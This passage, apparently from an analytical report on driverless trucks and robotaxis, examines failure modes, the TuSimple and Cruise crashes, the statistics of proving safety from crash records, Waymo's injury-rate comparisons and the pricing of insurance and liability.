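Counting trucks instead of crashes would count each crash between two trucks twice. Using NHTSA's truck counts would raise the estimate from 39 cents to 42.

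The figure for other traffic is rougher. It overstates the cost of minor crashes between two cars by treating them as if a truck had been involved, and it includes motorcycles, whose riders accounted for 6,366 of the year's deaths. The true figure for cars is therefore probably lower than 42 cents. City robotaxis also crash at lower speeds than the average car, so their crashes should be less deadly, though there are more chances to crash on city streets.

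The external cost of crashes is the part of the total cost that falls on others without compensation. USDOT tells grant applicants that roughly 17% of large-truck crash costs are external, compared with 10% for light vehicles. The truck figure comes from a 1997 study and is far below the 83% of deaths in large-truck crashes that occur outside the truck, probably because carriers already pay for much of the harm through insurance and other drivers accept some risk when they use the road.

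### Ways a driverless truck can fail

Mechanical faults are common on trucks. FMCSA's *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025) reports that inspectors ordered 22.6% of the vehicles they checked in 2023 off the road until they were repaired. The inspectors recorded 125,372 cases of badly adjusted brakes and 103,511 of flat or leaking tyres. They don't choose vehicles at random, so the rate for all trucks is probably lower. A human driver often notices a fault through a smell, a vibration or a pull on the wheel, and a driverless truck needs a sensor for each of these.

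The harm depends mostly on whether the truck detects the fault. If it does, the result is usually a stopped truck and a recovery bill, but otherwise the truck can crash at full speed. Suppose a software flaw caused one fatal crash every 10 million miles. At $15.23 million a crash, that would cost society $1.52 a mile, more than the $1.028 a mile that a driver costs. One crash every 100 million miles would cost 15 cents a mile, and one every billion miles 1.5 cents.

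**Brake fade.** On a long descent, the brakes have to absorb the energy that gravity adds. A 6% slope five miles long drops about 480 metres, which releases about 170 MJ from the reference truck, 11 times its kinetic energy at 65 mph. If air drag, tyres and engine braking absorbed half of that, the other half would heat ten 50 kg iron brake drums by about 370°C if none of the heat escaped. Hot drums expand away from the brake shoes and grip less, so the driver or the software has to slow down and choose a low gear before the descent. Software may do this better, because it can be given the slope and the truck's weight in advance. An electric robotaxi has to shed only a twentieth as much energy and can return much of it to the battery.

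If a front tyre bursts, the truck pulls hard to one side. The software has to recognise the burst within a fraction of a second and distinguish it from wind or a rutted road. It should then hold the wheel steady and slow down gently, because heavy braking makes the pull worse. A burst on one of the paired tyres further back is less dangerous to the truck, but it leaves rubber on the road that other vehicles may hit.

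Truck brakes work by air pressure, and strong springs apply them if the pressure drops too far. This prevents a runaway, but it may stop the truck in a traffic lane. A loss of electrical power disables the steering unless a backup takes over.

A blocked or dead sensor is easy to notice, but one that is slightly out of calibration still sends plausible data. Comparing data from cameras, radar and lidar can reveal the error, as long as the software doesn't discard the readings from the one accurate sensor.

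A tractor-trailer jackknifes when the tractor's rear wheels lose their sideways grip, usually from braking on a slippery road, and the trailer pushes the tractor round until the two fold together. The rig can then sweep across several lanes. Robotaxis can't jackknife because they have no trailer. Michigan Traffic Crash Facts' *Heavy Truck/Bus Involved Crashes* lists jackknifing, shifting cargo and overturning among the most harmful events in crashes involving heavy trucks or buses.

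**Hazardous cargo.** In 2022, 3,296 large trucks with hazardous-materials signs were in crashes, and 555 of them (17%) released their cargo, according to FMCSA. Half of those were carrying flammable liquid. When a truck releases such cargo, the harm depends more on what the cargo is and where the crash happens than on the speed of the crash. A developer can avoid the risk by refusing these loads, but would lose some business.

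### What it takes to stop safely

The minimal risk condition is harder to achieve for a truck than the name suggests, because a stopped truck is still a dangerous obstacle. A car that hits a stationary truck at 65 mph undergoes the same 62 mph change in speed as a stationary car that a truck hits at the same speed. In 2024, the truck was stopped in the road in 6.3% of fatal crashes between a large truck and one other vehicle, compared with 2.4% in which the other vehicle was stopped.

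A truck therefore has to get out of traffic. If the next open shoulder is three miles away, the truck's backup systems have to keep it driving for nearly three minutes at 65 mph. The shoulder has to be wide enough for a trailer 8.5 feet across and long enough for a rig of about 70 feet. After stopping, the truck must warn the traffic behind it.

A robotaxi can usually stop where it is on a city street. On a freeway it needs a safer place to stop, as a truck does. It fits on a narrower shoulder, but it may have passengers, who would undergo the 62 mph speed change if a truck hit it. A stopped truck with nobody aboard endangers only the people who run into it.

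Stopping can also do harm if the software is wrong about what happened. Pulling over is the right response to most faults, but not when someone is under the car, as happened with a Cruise robotaxi in 2023.

### When one fault affects every vehicle

Human drivers make mistakes independently. One driver falling asleep in Texas doesn't make another in Ohio more likely to do so. Driverless vehicles in a fleet run the same software, so a flaw in it affects all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

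Suppose each of 200 trucks has a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking down on any day. If the breakdowns are independent, the fleet has about seven a year, spread out. If they share one cause, all 200 trucks stop on the same day, on average once every 27 years. The average number of breakdowns is the same in both cases, but when all the trucks stop at once, the fleet can't cover its customers' loads and may block several highways.

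Shared causes of failure also make backups less effective. If a main computer and its backup each fail on 1 trip in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 trip in a million. If 5% of the failures come from something the two share, such as a line of code or a power supply, both fail on about 1 trip in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. A backup running different software therefore protects the truck better than an identical copy.

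### TuSimple, April 2022

In December 2021, TuSimple, a San Diego company, sent a truck 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix with nobody aboard. On April 6, 2022, another of its trucks was travelling at about 65 mph on Interstate 10 near Tucson, with a safety driver and an engineer in the cab. Soon after they switched on the self-driving system, the truck swerved left across the highway and hit a concrete barrier. It hit no other vehicle, and nobody was seriously hurt.

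According to TuSimple's internal account, which The Wall Street Journal reported that August, the software had carried out a command to turn left that was about two and a half minutes old. The crew hadn't restarted the system properly before switching it on, so the old command was still waiting. TuSimple attributed the crash to human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that the software should never have obeyed so old a command, whatever the crew did. Their argument is stronger, because checking the age of a command is a simple precaution and a truck with nobody in the cab depends on it completely.

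Luck and the angle of impact kept the damage small. A truck that hits a barrier at a shallow angle keeps most of its speed along the road. At 15 degrees, for example, only about 1 MJ of its 15.3 MJ of kinetic energy comes from its motion toward the barrier. The concrete protected the traffic beyond it, but a car in the next lane would have had much less protection.

The flaw was in the shared software, so TuSimple grounded its whole fleet and added automatic checks before letting the trucks drive themselves again. Federal regulators opened an investigation. The company announced in December 2023 that it was closing its US operations, but the crash was only part of the reason. Its board had dismissed the chief executive in October 2022 over dealings with Hydron, a start-up with operations in China.

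### Cruise, October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 19 mph and stopped on top of her.

After first stopping, the car moved again because its software had classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull out of traffic after one. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries, even though the car at 19 mph carried less than 1/200 of the energy of a loaded truck at highway speed. Much of the harm came from the pullover routine, which engineers had written to make the car safer.

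Cruise's dealings with regulators made the consequences worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had not told it about the dragging at their first meeting. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and two days later the company stopped driverless service across the country. In November it recalled the software on all 950 of its cars. The chief executive resigned that month, and in December Cruise dismissed nine other leaders and cut about 900 jobs, nearly a quarter of its staff.

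The direct payments were small by comparison. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. The press reported that it settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

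It is hard to tell how much of that loss came from the crash and how much from the way Cruise reported it. A prompt and full account might have led to a shorter suspension, because the software error was fixable. But General Motors was already losing billions of dollars on Cruise and might have given up on it anyway. For investors, the main lesson is that a driverless operator can lose permission to run all of its vehicles after a single crash, and that this loss is much larger than the claim.

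### The cost of grounding a truck fleet

A fleet of 200 trucks that each drive 150,000 miles a year at $2 a mile earns about $164,000 a day. If a fault grounds them all, the operator saves on fuel but still pays about $24,300 a year for each tractor and $30,000 a year for each $150,000 kit, spread over five years. The idle fleet therefore costs about $30,000 a day, not counting staff and terminals. Over six months, that comes to about $5.4 million, and the lost customers may cost more.

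The automated tractors now in service still have a cab and controls, so a carrier could put drivers back in them, unlike purpose-built robotaxis such as Zoox's, which have no steering wheel. Each truck would then drive about 85,991 miles a year instead of 150,000, and the carrier would be paying for both a driver and an unused automated-driving kit. It would also have to find 200 drivers at short notice, which is difficult if it has let its own go. A carrier that automates only some of its trucks keeps a reserve of drivers, and for the first few years that reserve may be worth more than the wages it would save by automating the rest.

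## Measuring whether driverless vehicles crash less

Aurora's driverless trucks had covered about 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton. Human-driven trucks would average about 0.16 injury crashes over that distance. If Aurora's software were only as safe as human drivers, it would still have had about an 85% chance of no injury crashes, so a clean record is very weak evidence that the trucks are safer. Waymo's robotaxis have driven about 600 times as far, and there is strong evidence that they crash less than human drivers on city streets.

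### How many miles a clean record needs

Suppose a fleet crashes at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile. If crashes are independent, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a fleet drives $n$ miles without a crash, the 95% upper limit on its true crash rate is $3/n$ per mile. A fleet with a higher rate would have had at least one crash in that distance more than 95% of the time.

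Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at RAND, estimated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. US traffic crashes then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

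In 2024, large trucks were in 1.58 fatal crashes and 37 injury crashes per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by those rates gives 190 million miles for fatal crashes and 8 million for injury crashes. The table shows how long 200 trucks would take to drive those distances at 200,000 miles a year each, and how the requirement grows if the fleet has some crashes.

| Crashes so far | Miles needed, injury crashes | Time | Miles needed, fatal crashes | Time |
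|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 million | 11 weeks | 190 million | 4.7 years |
| 1 | 13 million | 17 weeks | 300 million | 7.5 years |
| 2 | 17 million | 22 weeks | 400 million | 10 years |
| 3 | 21 million | 27 weeks | 490 million | 12 years |

The later rows matter because even a safe fleet will probably have some crashes. Trucks twice as safe as today's would have only a 22% chance of covering 190 million miles without a fatal crash.

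The times are also optimistic because they assume that the average truck covers nearly as many miles as Aurora's busiest driverless truck did in a good month. Aurora (2025) told analysts that this truck covered nearly 18,000 miles in one month, which is a pace of about 216,000 miles a year. If trucks average 150,000 miles a year instead, reaching the first fatal-crash threshold takes 6.3 years.

Hardware and software will change several times in that period, and Aurora is already preparing its third kit. An analyst can pool the miles from all versions, which assumes the new ones are at least as safe, or restart the count with each version and never reach 190 million miles. The formula also assumes that crashes are independent, but a fault shared by every truck, such as a bad software update, could cause many crashes in a fleet with a clean record.

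### Aurora's miles so far

Aurora passed 250,000 driverless miles in January 2026, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). It then added about 190,000 by June, or roughly 35,000 a month. At that pace, the total would be about 620,000 in early December 2026. If 25 of the new tractors had also each driven 4,000 miles a week since the start of October, the total would be about 1.5 million.

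Even 1.5 million miles would show little about whether driverless vehicles crash less than human drivers, who would average 0.56 injury crashes over that distance and have none 57% of the time. After 440,000 miles with no injury crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is 6.8 injury crashes per million miles, 18 times the human rate. Such a record can rule out an extremely dangerous system but can't distinguish a good one from an average one.

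### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by June 2026. The total was 170.7 million by the end of 2025, according to Waymo disclosures cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals below are based on the published counts and treat the human rate as exact.

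| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo's own researchers developed the method. The latest peer-reviewed version, by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. They start with police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where Waymo operates and keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

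The human rate for injury crashes also includes a correction for the 32% that people never report to the police. Dividing by 0.68 raises the rate by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo said in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury, and without the correction that figure would be about 510. The correction is reasonable, since driverless-car companies have to report every injury crash, but it is a national average and local reporting habits differ.

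The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on about three Waymo crashes, against 58 expected. Waymo counts a crash as serious-injury only after it obtains a police report confirming the injury. Three more confirmed cases would cut the reduction to 90%.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it says it has driven too few miles for one to be statistically significant. At the rate in the insurers' data described below, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. The difference would be significant only if Waymo had been in at most one.

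### An outside check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by three researchers at IIHS, the insurers' research institute, is the best independent study. It uses the crash reports that driverless-vehicle companies must file with NHTSA, which until 2025 covered even trivial contact. The researchers merged duplicates, removed incidents such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, and read the remaining 736 reports. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported only 159 of these crashes (22%) to the police. Comparing the raw reports with police data therefore makes the crash rate of driverless vehicles look more than four times as high as it is.

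Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That rate, 1.28 crashes per million miles, is 68% lower (95% interval 60–75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. For injury crashes alone the reduction was 81%, almost the same as the 82% in Waymo's study. The two studies are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's own crash reports and mileage.

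The middle columns of the next table give Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026. The last column gives the IIHS ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate for all police-reportable crashes, where 1 means no difference. The categories match only roughly.

| Crash type | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | IIHS ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) |
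| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Sideswipe or lane change | 68 | 12 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

The IIHS intervals for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are wide because Waymo had only five such crashes in the study. No Waymo was in a fatal crash during the study's 50 million miles, but human drivers would also have had no fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time.

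### Criticisms, and how well Waymo answers them

Crashes involving an empty car put fewer people at risk of injury. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty when they crashed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The second point is convincing because the reduction in airbag deployments is also 82%.

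The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard, and the IIHS researchers agree that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a service safe. Waymo answers that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In simulation, it compares its software with a model of a driver who is sober and always watching for hazards. For an investor, the average driver is still the right comparison, because that is who the robotaxi replaces.

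The choice of benchmark makes the most difference in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS estimate is 1.27, or 1.87 after correcting for unreported crashes. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to geography, since IIHS included Oakland and the suburbs while Waymo weighted its estimate towards dense city streets. Waymo's weighting better matches where its cars drive, but its San Francisco result depends heavily on it. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark, but would be only 64% below the corrected IIHS figure.

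Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as one where another driver swerves to avoid it and hits a pole. Police data also leave out untouched vehicles, so the comparison is fair, but it misses the harm a vehicle causes without contact, as well as blocked junctions.

Robotaxis could also offset the gains by adding miles that nobody would otherwise have driven. At 18% of the human injury crash rate, they would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

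### What carries over to trucks

Very little of this record applies directly to an 80,000 lb truck at 65 mph. Both studies exclude freeways, and none of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on a road with a limit above 45 mph. Nearly half of the injury crashes Waymo avoided were at intersections, which a highway truck seldom crosses. Stopping safely is also harder for a truck. The IIHS researchers also warn that their results may not hold for operators other than Waymo.

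Truck drivers are harder to beat than car drivers in one respect, because drunk driving plays a much smaller part in their fatal crashes.

Some advantages should carry over. Software doesn't get tired or look at a phone, and it can keep a safe following distance all day. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Jang, who covers every operator that files reports, found that driverless vehicles hit another vehicle from behind about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Leaving out the largest operator barely changes the ratio, so the pattern may not be unique to Waymo, though the interval becomes wide.

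The rate at which other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars was only 40% lower, with an interval from 65% lower to 3% higher. This is the less encouraging result for trucks, because when a car hits the back of a trailer at highway speed, the car's occupants often die.

### Evidence before the miles exist

Truck developers can't wait five years for a crash record, so they rely on other evidence. They organise most of it into a safety case, which lists the hazards, sets a criterion for each one and gives evidence that the system meets it. A good safety case exposes gaps in the reasoning before launch, but it can't cover a hazard that nobody thought of. Kodiak's figure of 93% complete measures progress through the company's own list, not how often its trucks would crash.

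Simulation lets developers test rare events thousands of times. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, the sample contains only crashes that humans had, so it can't include mistakes that only software makes, such as a Cruise car pulling over with a woman under it. The results also depend on how realistically the simulated drivers and sensors behave.

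Supervised driving tests the real truck on real roads, but the person aboard prevents some of the crashes that would have counted in its record. Developers replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what would have happened without it, so these estimates are open to the same doubts as other simulation results. Supervised driving is a good way to find problems, but it gives a poor measure of how rare the remaining ones are.

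Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a fleet records them quickly. One measure of a near miss is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. A truck at 65 mph that is 45 metres behind a car doing 45 mph is about five seconds from hitting it. Fewer near misses probably mean fewer ordinary rear-end crashes. Near misses are a poor guide to sudden software faults, because none gave warning before the TuSimple truck executed an old command.

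An independent auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures and whether the evidence supports its claims. Waymo, for example, had an outside firm audit its remote assistance. An audit can't establish a crash rate, and the company usually chooses and pays the auditor.

No US federal agency has to approve this evidence before a driverless truck goes into service. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate and force a recall afterwards. States can also require permits, and California suspended Cruise's. Companies must report crashes but not miles, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for operators that publish their mileage.

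### Common errors in reading a crash record

Zero at-fault crashes do not prove that driverless trucks are safe. In October 2025, Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported more than 100,000 driverless miles with "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions". Human truck drivers would cover 100,000 miles without any injury crash, whoever was at fault, about 96% of the time. A count of at-fault crashes should also be compared with the human at-fault rate. If truck drivers cause half of their injury crashes, it would take 16 million miles without an at-fault injury crash, instead of 8 million without any injury crash, to show that driverless trucks are safer.

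Operators also write the accounts of their own crashes, so they decide how to describe their vehicle's role. Jang had a language model read these accounts for 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed the driverless vehicle hitting the other one. From the text alone, the model identified the driverless vehicle as the one that hit the other in only 7. The IIHS researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 driverless crashes.

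Mixing supervised and driverless driving can distort a safety record in either direction. Aurora's 34 trucks with warning beacons drove more than 500,000 miles between October 2025 and January 2026, but the company's driverless total rose by only about 150,000 in roughly the same period. Counting all of those miles as driverless would more than triple Aurora's apparent driverless experience for the period. Dividing all 89 of Waymo's police-reportable crashes by its driverless miles overstates its driverless crash rate by 39%, because 25 of the crashes happened during supervised driving. Most of Aurora's driverless miles up to July 2026 probably had an observer in the cab. Even if the observer never drove, those miles are weaker evidence about trucks with nobody on board.

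A crash between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. National police data for 2022 show 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's own record counts its vehicles, so it should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers appear to crash 74% more often.

For trucks, an easy mistake is to compare highway miles with a benchmark for all roads. The rate of 37 injury crashes per 100 million miles includes city streets and rural two-lane roads, where crashes are more frequent than on interstates. If, for illustration, the interstate rate is half as high, human drivers would be expected to have 0.08 injury crashes over Aurora's 440,000 miles instead of 0.16, and their chance of having no injury crashes rises from 85% to 92%. The mileage needed doubles to 16 million for injury crashes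 and, if the fatal rate is also half as high, to 380 million for fatal ones.

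## Working out the cost of insurance and liability

Premiums, uninsured losses and lawsuits cost the largest US trucking fleets 16.6 cents a mile. Even if automation eliminated all of that, the saving would be only about a sixth of what the driver costs. At first, driverless trucks will probably cost more to insure than ordinary ones, even if they crash less, because insurers have so little evidence about them.

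### How insurers build a premium

An insurer starts with the claims it expects to pay, which is how often claims occur multiplied by their average size. It then adds its expenses and profit, and a loading for uncertainty:

$$P = \frac{f \times s + u}{1 - e}$$

Here $f$ is the number of claims per mile, $s$ the average claim, $u$ the loading per mile and $e$ the share of the premium that covers expenses and profit. Suppose trucks with drivers cause one claim per million miles, averaging $70,000. Expected claims are then 7 cents a mile. If expenses and profit take 30% of the premium and there is no loading, the premium is 10 cents a mile, close to the average for trucks.

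Now suppose a driverless truck halves the cost of claims, to 3.5 cents a mile. A fair premium would be 5 cents, but the insurer doesn't know how safe the truck is. It might think there is an 80% chance that the software halves the cost and a 20% chance that it triples it to 21 cents. Its expected cost is then 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 21 = 7 cents, the same as for a human driver.

The premium also includes a loading for the risk that the insurer has misjudged the software. In an ordinary fleet, good and bad drivers average out, but when trucks share software, an insurer that is wrong about one is wrong about all of them. A fleet of 200 trucks covering 200,000 miles each drives 40 million miles a year. At 7 cents a mile, the insurer collects $2.8 million for claims but would have to pay $8.4 million in the bad case, so it needs the other $5.6 million in reserve. If investors want a 10% return on that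 money, it costs 1.4 cents a mile, and the premium rises to (7 + 1.4) ÷ 0.7 = 12 cents. Insuring a truck that is twice as safe as a human driver therefore costs 20% more than insuring a human-driven truck.

The premium falls as the record grows. Actuaries weigh a customer's own record against everyone else's with a credibility weight:

$$Z = \frac{w}{w + K}$$

Here $w$ is the number of miles the customer has driven, and $K$ is the number at which its own record gets half the weight. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* calculates these weights for Waymo from 648 crashes over about 116 million miles. They range from 0.12 in Austin, where Waymo drove 7 million of those miles, to 0.46 in Phoenix, where it drove 47 million. Both weights give a $K$ of about 56 million miles. The next table applies that value to the truck that halves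 claims.

| Driverless miles so far | Weight on the truck's own record | Expected claims per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 0.03 | 6.9 cents |
| 40 million | 0.42 | 5.5 cents |
| 200 million | 0.78 | 4.3 cents |
| 1 billion | 0.95 | 3.7 cents |

Aurora had driven at most 1.5 million driverless miles by early December 2026, so its record should hardly affect its premium yet. The table probably gives a driving record too much weight, because the Waymo data include minor contacts that never lead to a claim. Insurance claims are about a tenth as common as the incidents in those data, so an insurer needs more miles to learn from them.

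When the software changes or the vehicles move to a new place, the insurer can't be sure that the old record still applies. For a hypothetical Waymo launch in Boston, the paper's 95% interval ran from 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles.

Apollo, an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market, has covered driverless vehicles since 2015. In William Blair's *Autonomous Vehicles and the Evolving Auto Insurance Market*, Apollo's president, Chris Moore, says the company charges by the mile and still blends its data with claims from human drivers. He considers a driverless fleet simpler to insure in one respect, because all its vehicles have the same driver and the insurer doesn't have to worry about which employees the customer puts at the wheel.

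### What trucks pay now

The average carrier's premium of 10.6 cents a mile covers liability to other people and damage to cargo. Large fleets pay less in premiums but bear more of their losses themselves. ATRI adds the two together with legal costs and payouts to get the total cost of risk. For fleets with more than 1,000 trucks in 2025, it was:

| Item | Cents per mile |
|---|---|
| Premiums | 7.6 |
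| Losses the carrier pays itself | 5.4 |
| Litigation | 3.6 |
| **Total** | **16.6** |

That is about $14,300 a year for the reference truck and $33,200 for one that covers 200,000 miles. Litigation costs the largest fleets a lot partly because plaintiffs demand more from companies with more money. A well-funded developer of driverless trucks should expect similarly large demands, even if it runs only a few trucks.

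Small carriers pay the most in premiums. In 2024, fleets of 5 to 25 trucks paid nearly twice as much per mile as fleets of 101 to 250, according to Lockridge (2026), in *Truck Crash Rates Are Down. So Why Do Insurance Costs Keep Rising?*

Premiums have risen even though trucks crash less. ATRI (2026) reports that liability premiums rose 18.6% between 2021 and 2024, to 10.2 cents a mile, while the crash rate of heavy trucks fell 2.6%. Liability losses per mile rose 33.1% among the carriers it surveyed. Together those changes imply that the average crash cost about 37% more, or about 21% more after inflation. (This is a rough estimate, because the losses come from a survey and the crash rate covers the whole industry.)

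Insurers have lost money on commercial vehicles in nine of the last ten years, so they have little room to offer low premiums to an untested customer. *Fleets paying more for less insurance coverage* (Cannon, 2026) reports that the average increase on renewal slowed from 10.4% to 5.8% in early 2026.

Carriers that kept more of their own risk had lower combined losses and premiums, whatever their size. ATRI attributes this to lower premiums and greater attention to safety, but safe carriers may also be more willing to keep their risk. If a driverless operator trusts its software more than its insurer does, it has a good reason to keep more of its risk too, as long as it can survive a year of heavy losses.

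### Taxis, ride-hailing and private cars

Cars cost at least as much per mile to insure as heavy trucks, because they spread their premiums over fewer miles. At a round US figure of $1,800 a year for full cover, a private owner who drives 12,000 miles a year pays 15 cents a mile. Part of that pays for damage to the owner's own car, a type of cover that ATRI's truck figure leaves out.

Taxi and ride-hailing insurance costs are harder to estimate. Taxi premiums vary widely by city, and a ride-hailing driver's personal policy covers only some of the driving. The ride-hailing company insures the trip, usually for $1 million while a passenger is aboard. If commercial insurance costs a hypothetical $8,000 a year, a full-time driver who drives 41,900 miles a year pays 19 cents a mile. At the same premium, insurance for a robotaxi driving 63,000 miles a year would cost 13 cents a mile.

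### The legal minimum

Since January 1985, federal rules have required for-hire carriers of general freight to have at least $750,000 of liability cover. FMCSA calculates that this minimum would have been $2.19 million in 2024 if it had risen with general prices, and $3.73 million if it had risen with medical prices. Carriers need $1 million of cover for oil and some other hazardous cargo, and $5 million for the most dangerous cargo.

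Most carriers buy slightly more than the minimum. In an analysis by the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby group, 83% of policies for trucks above 26,000 lb had a limit of exactly $1 million, before any excess coverage. The same analysis estimated how often a claim exceeds a given size:

| Claim larger than | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1.40% |
| $1 million | 0.73% |
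| $2 million | 0.31% |

The data came from two of the ten largest truck insurers and are more than ten years old, so the shares are probably higher now. Although these claims are rare, they account for much of the money. The Trucking Alliance, a group of carriers that wants a higher insurance minimum, tracked 8,692 settlements from 2005 to 2011. If every carrier had held only $750,000 of coverage, that insurance would not have covered 42% of the settlement money.

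The federal insurance minimum is the same for a driverless truck as for any other truck, but states add their own rules. California requires a company to have $5 million in insurance or other proof that it can pay before it tests or deploys driverless vehicles. Texas requires only what an ordinary vehicle of the same kind must carry. Both requirements are far below the largest awards.

### One very large award

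Suppose a jury awards $100 million against an operator after a crash. The next table spreads the award over one year's driving, assuming 200,000 miles per truck.

| Trucks | Miles a year | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 million | $2.50 |
| 2,000 | 400 million | 25 cents |
| 20,000 | 4 billion | 2.5 cents |
| 100,000 | 20 billion | 0.5 cents |

For the 200-truck fleet, the award costs more per mile than the $2.336 total cost of running an average truck. It would add little to the largest fleet's cost per mile, but that fleet would face such awards far more often. Trucking and automotive companies together received 15 major verdicts in 2024, totalling $4.1 billion, according to FreightWaves' *SONAR Sitrep*. If all 15 had been about trucks, there would have been one for every 22 billion truck miles. At that rate, the 200-truck fleet would face one about every 550 years and the 100,000-truck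 fleet about one a year. Spread over all truck miles, the $4.1 billion comes to only 1.2 cents a mile.

The average cost is therefore modest, but small fleets still need insurance because they couldn't survive a bad year. Carriers buy this protection in layers of excess coverage. ATRI found that the layer from $5 million to $10 million cost 1.58 cents a mile in 2024, up 34% since 2021, and the layer from $10 million to $15 million cost 1.05 cents, up 45%. For 200 trucks covering 200,000 miles each, those two layers cost about $1.05 million a year.

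ATRI's figures stop at $15 million. If each further $5 million layer cost two-thirds as much as the one below it, as the second layer did, cover from $15 million to $100 million would add 2.1 cents a mile. That is probably too low, because insurers want a minimum payment for every layer, however unlikely a claim on it. They may also charge a driverless fleet more for these layers, since a single fault could cause several large claims at once. EPIC Brokers (2026), an insurance broker, points out that insurers model catastrophes by geography, as with hurricanes, and have no category for a digital failure that hits trucks in different places at the same time.

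### How often juries award so much

ATRI estimates that plaintiffs filed 12,817 injury and damage cases involving tractor-trailers in state courts in 2022. The number of cases grew by 3.7% a year from 2014, and injury and fatal crashes involving large trucks by 3.6%, so people were hardly more likely to sue after a crash. Awards in the larger half grew faster, by an average of 5.7% a year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *ATRI Study Examines the Scale and Causes of Growing Trucking Litigation Awards* (2025). At that rate they double in about 12 years, which would cancel the savings from software that halves the number of such cases.

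The median nuclear verdict (an award of $10 million or more) was $36 million in 2022. Articles about trucking often quote this figure, but it covers lawsuits of every kind, as NEFI's *ATRI Publishes Analysis Of Growing Crash Truck Litigation Awards* (2026) notes. Averages for trucking depend heavily on which cases the researcher collects. In *Lawsuit burden for truckers*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits, gives an average of more than $27 million across 154 verdicts and settlements, before appeals and reductions. ATRI's 2025 study put the national median at $1.3 million, which is a better guide to a typical award.

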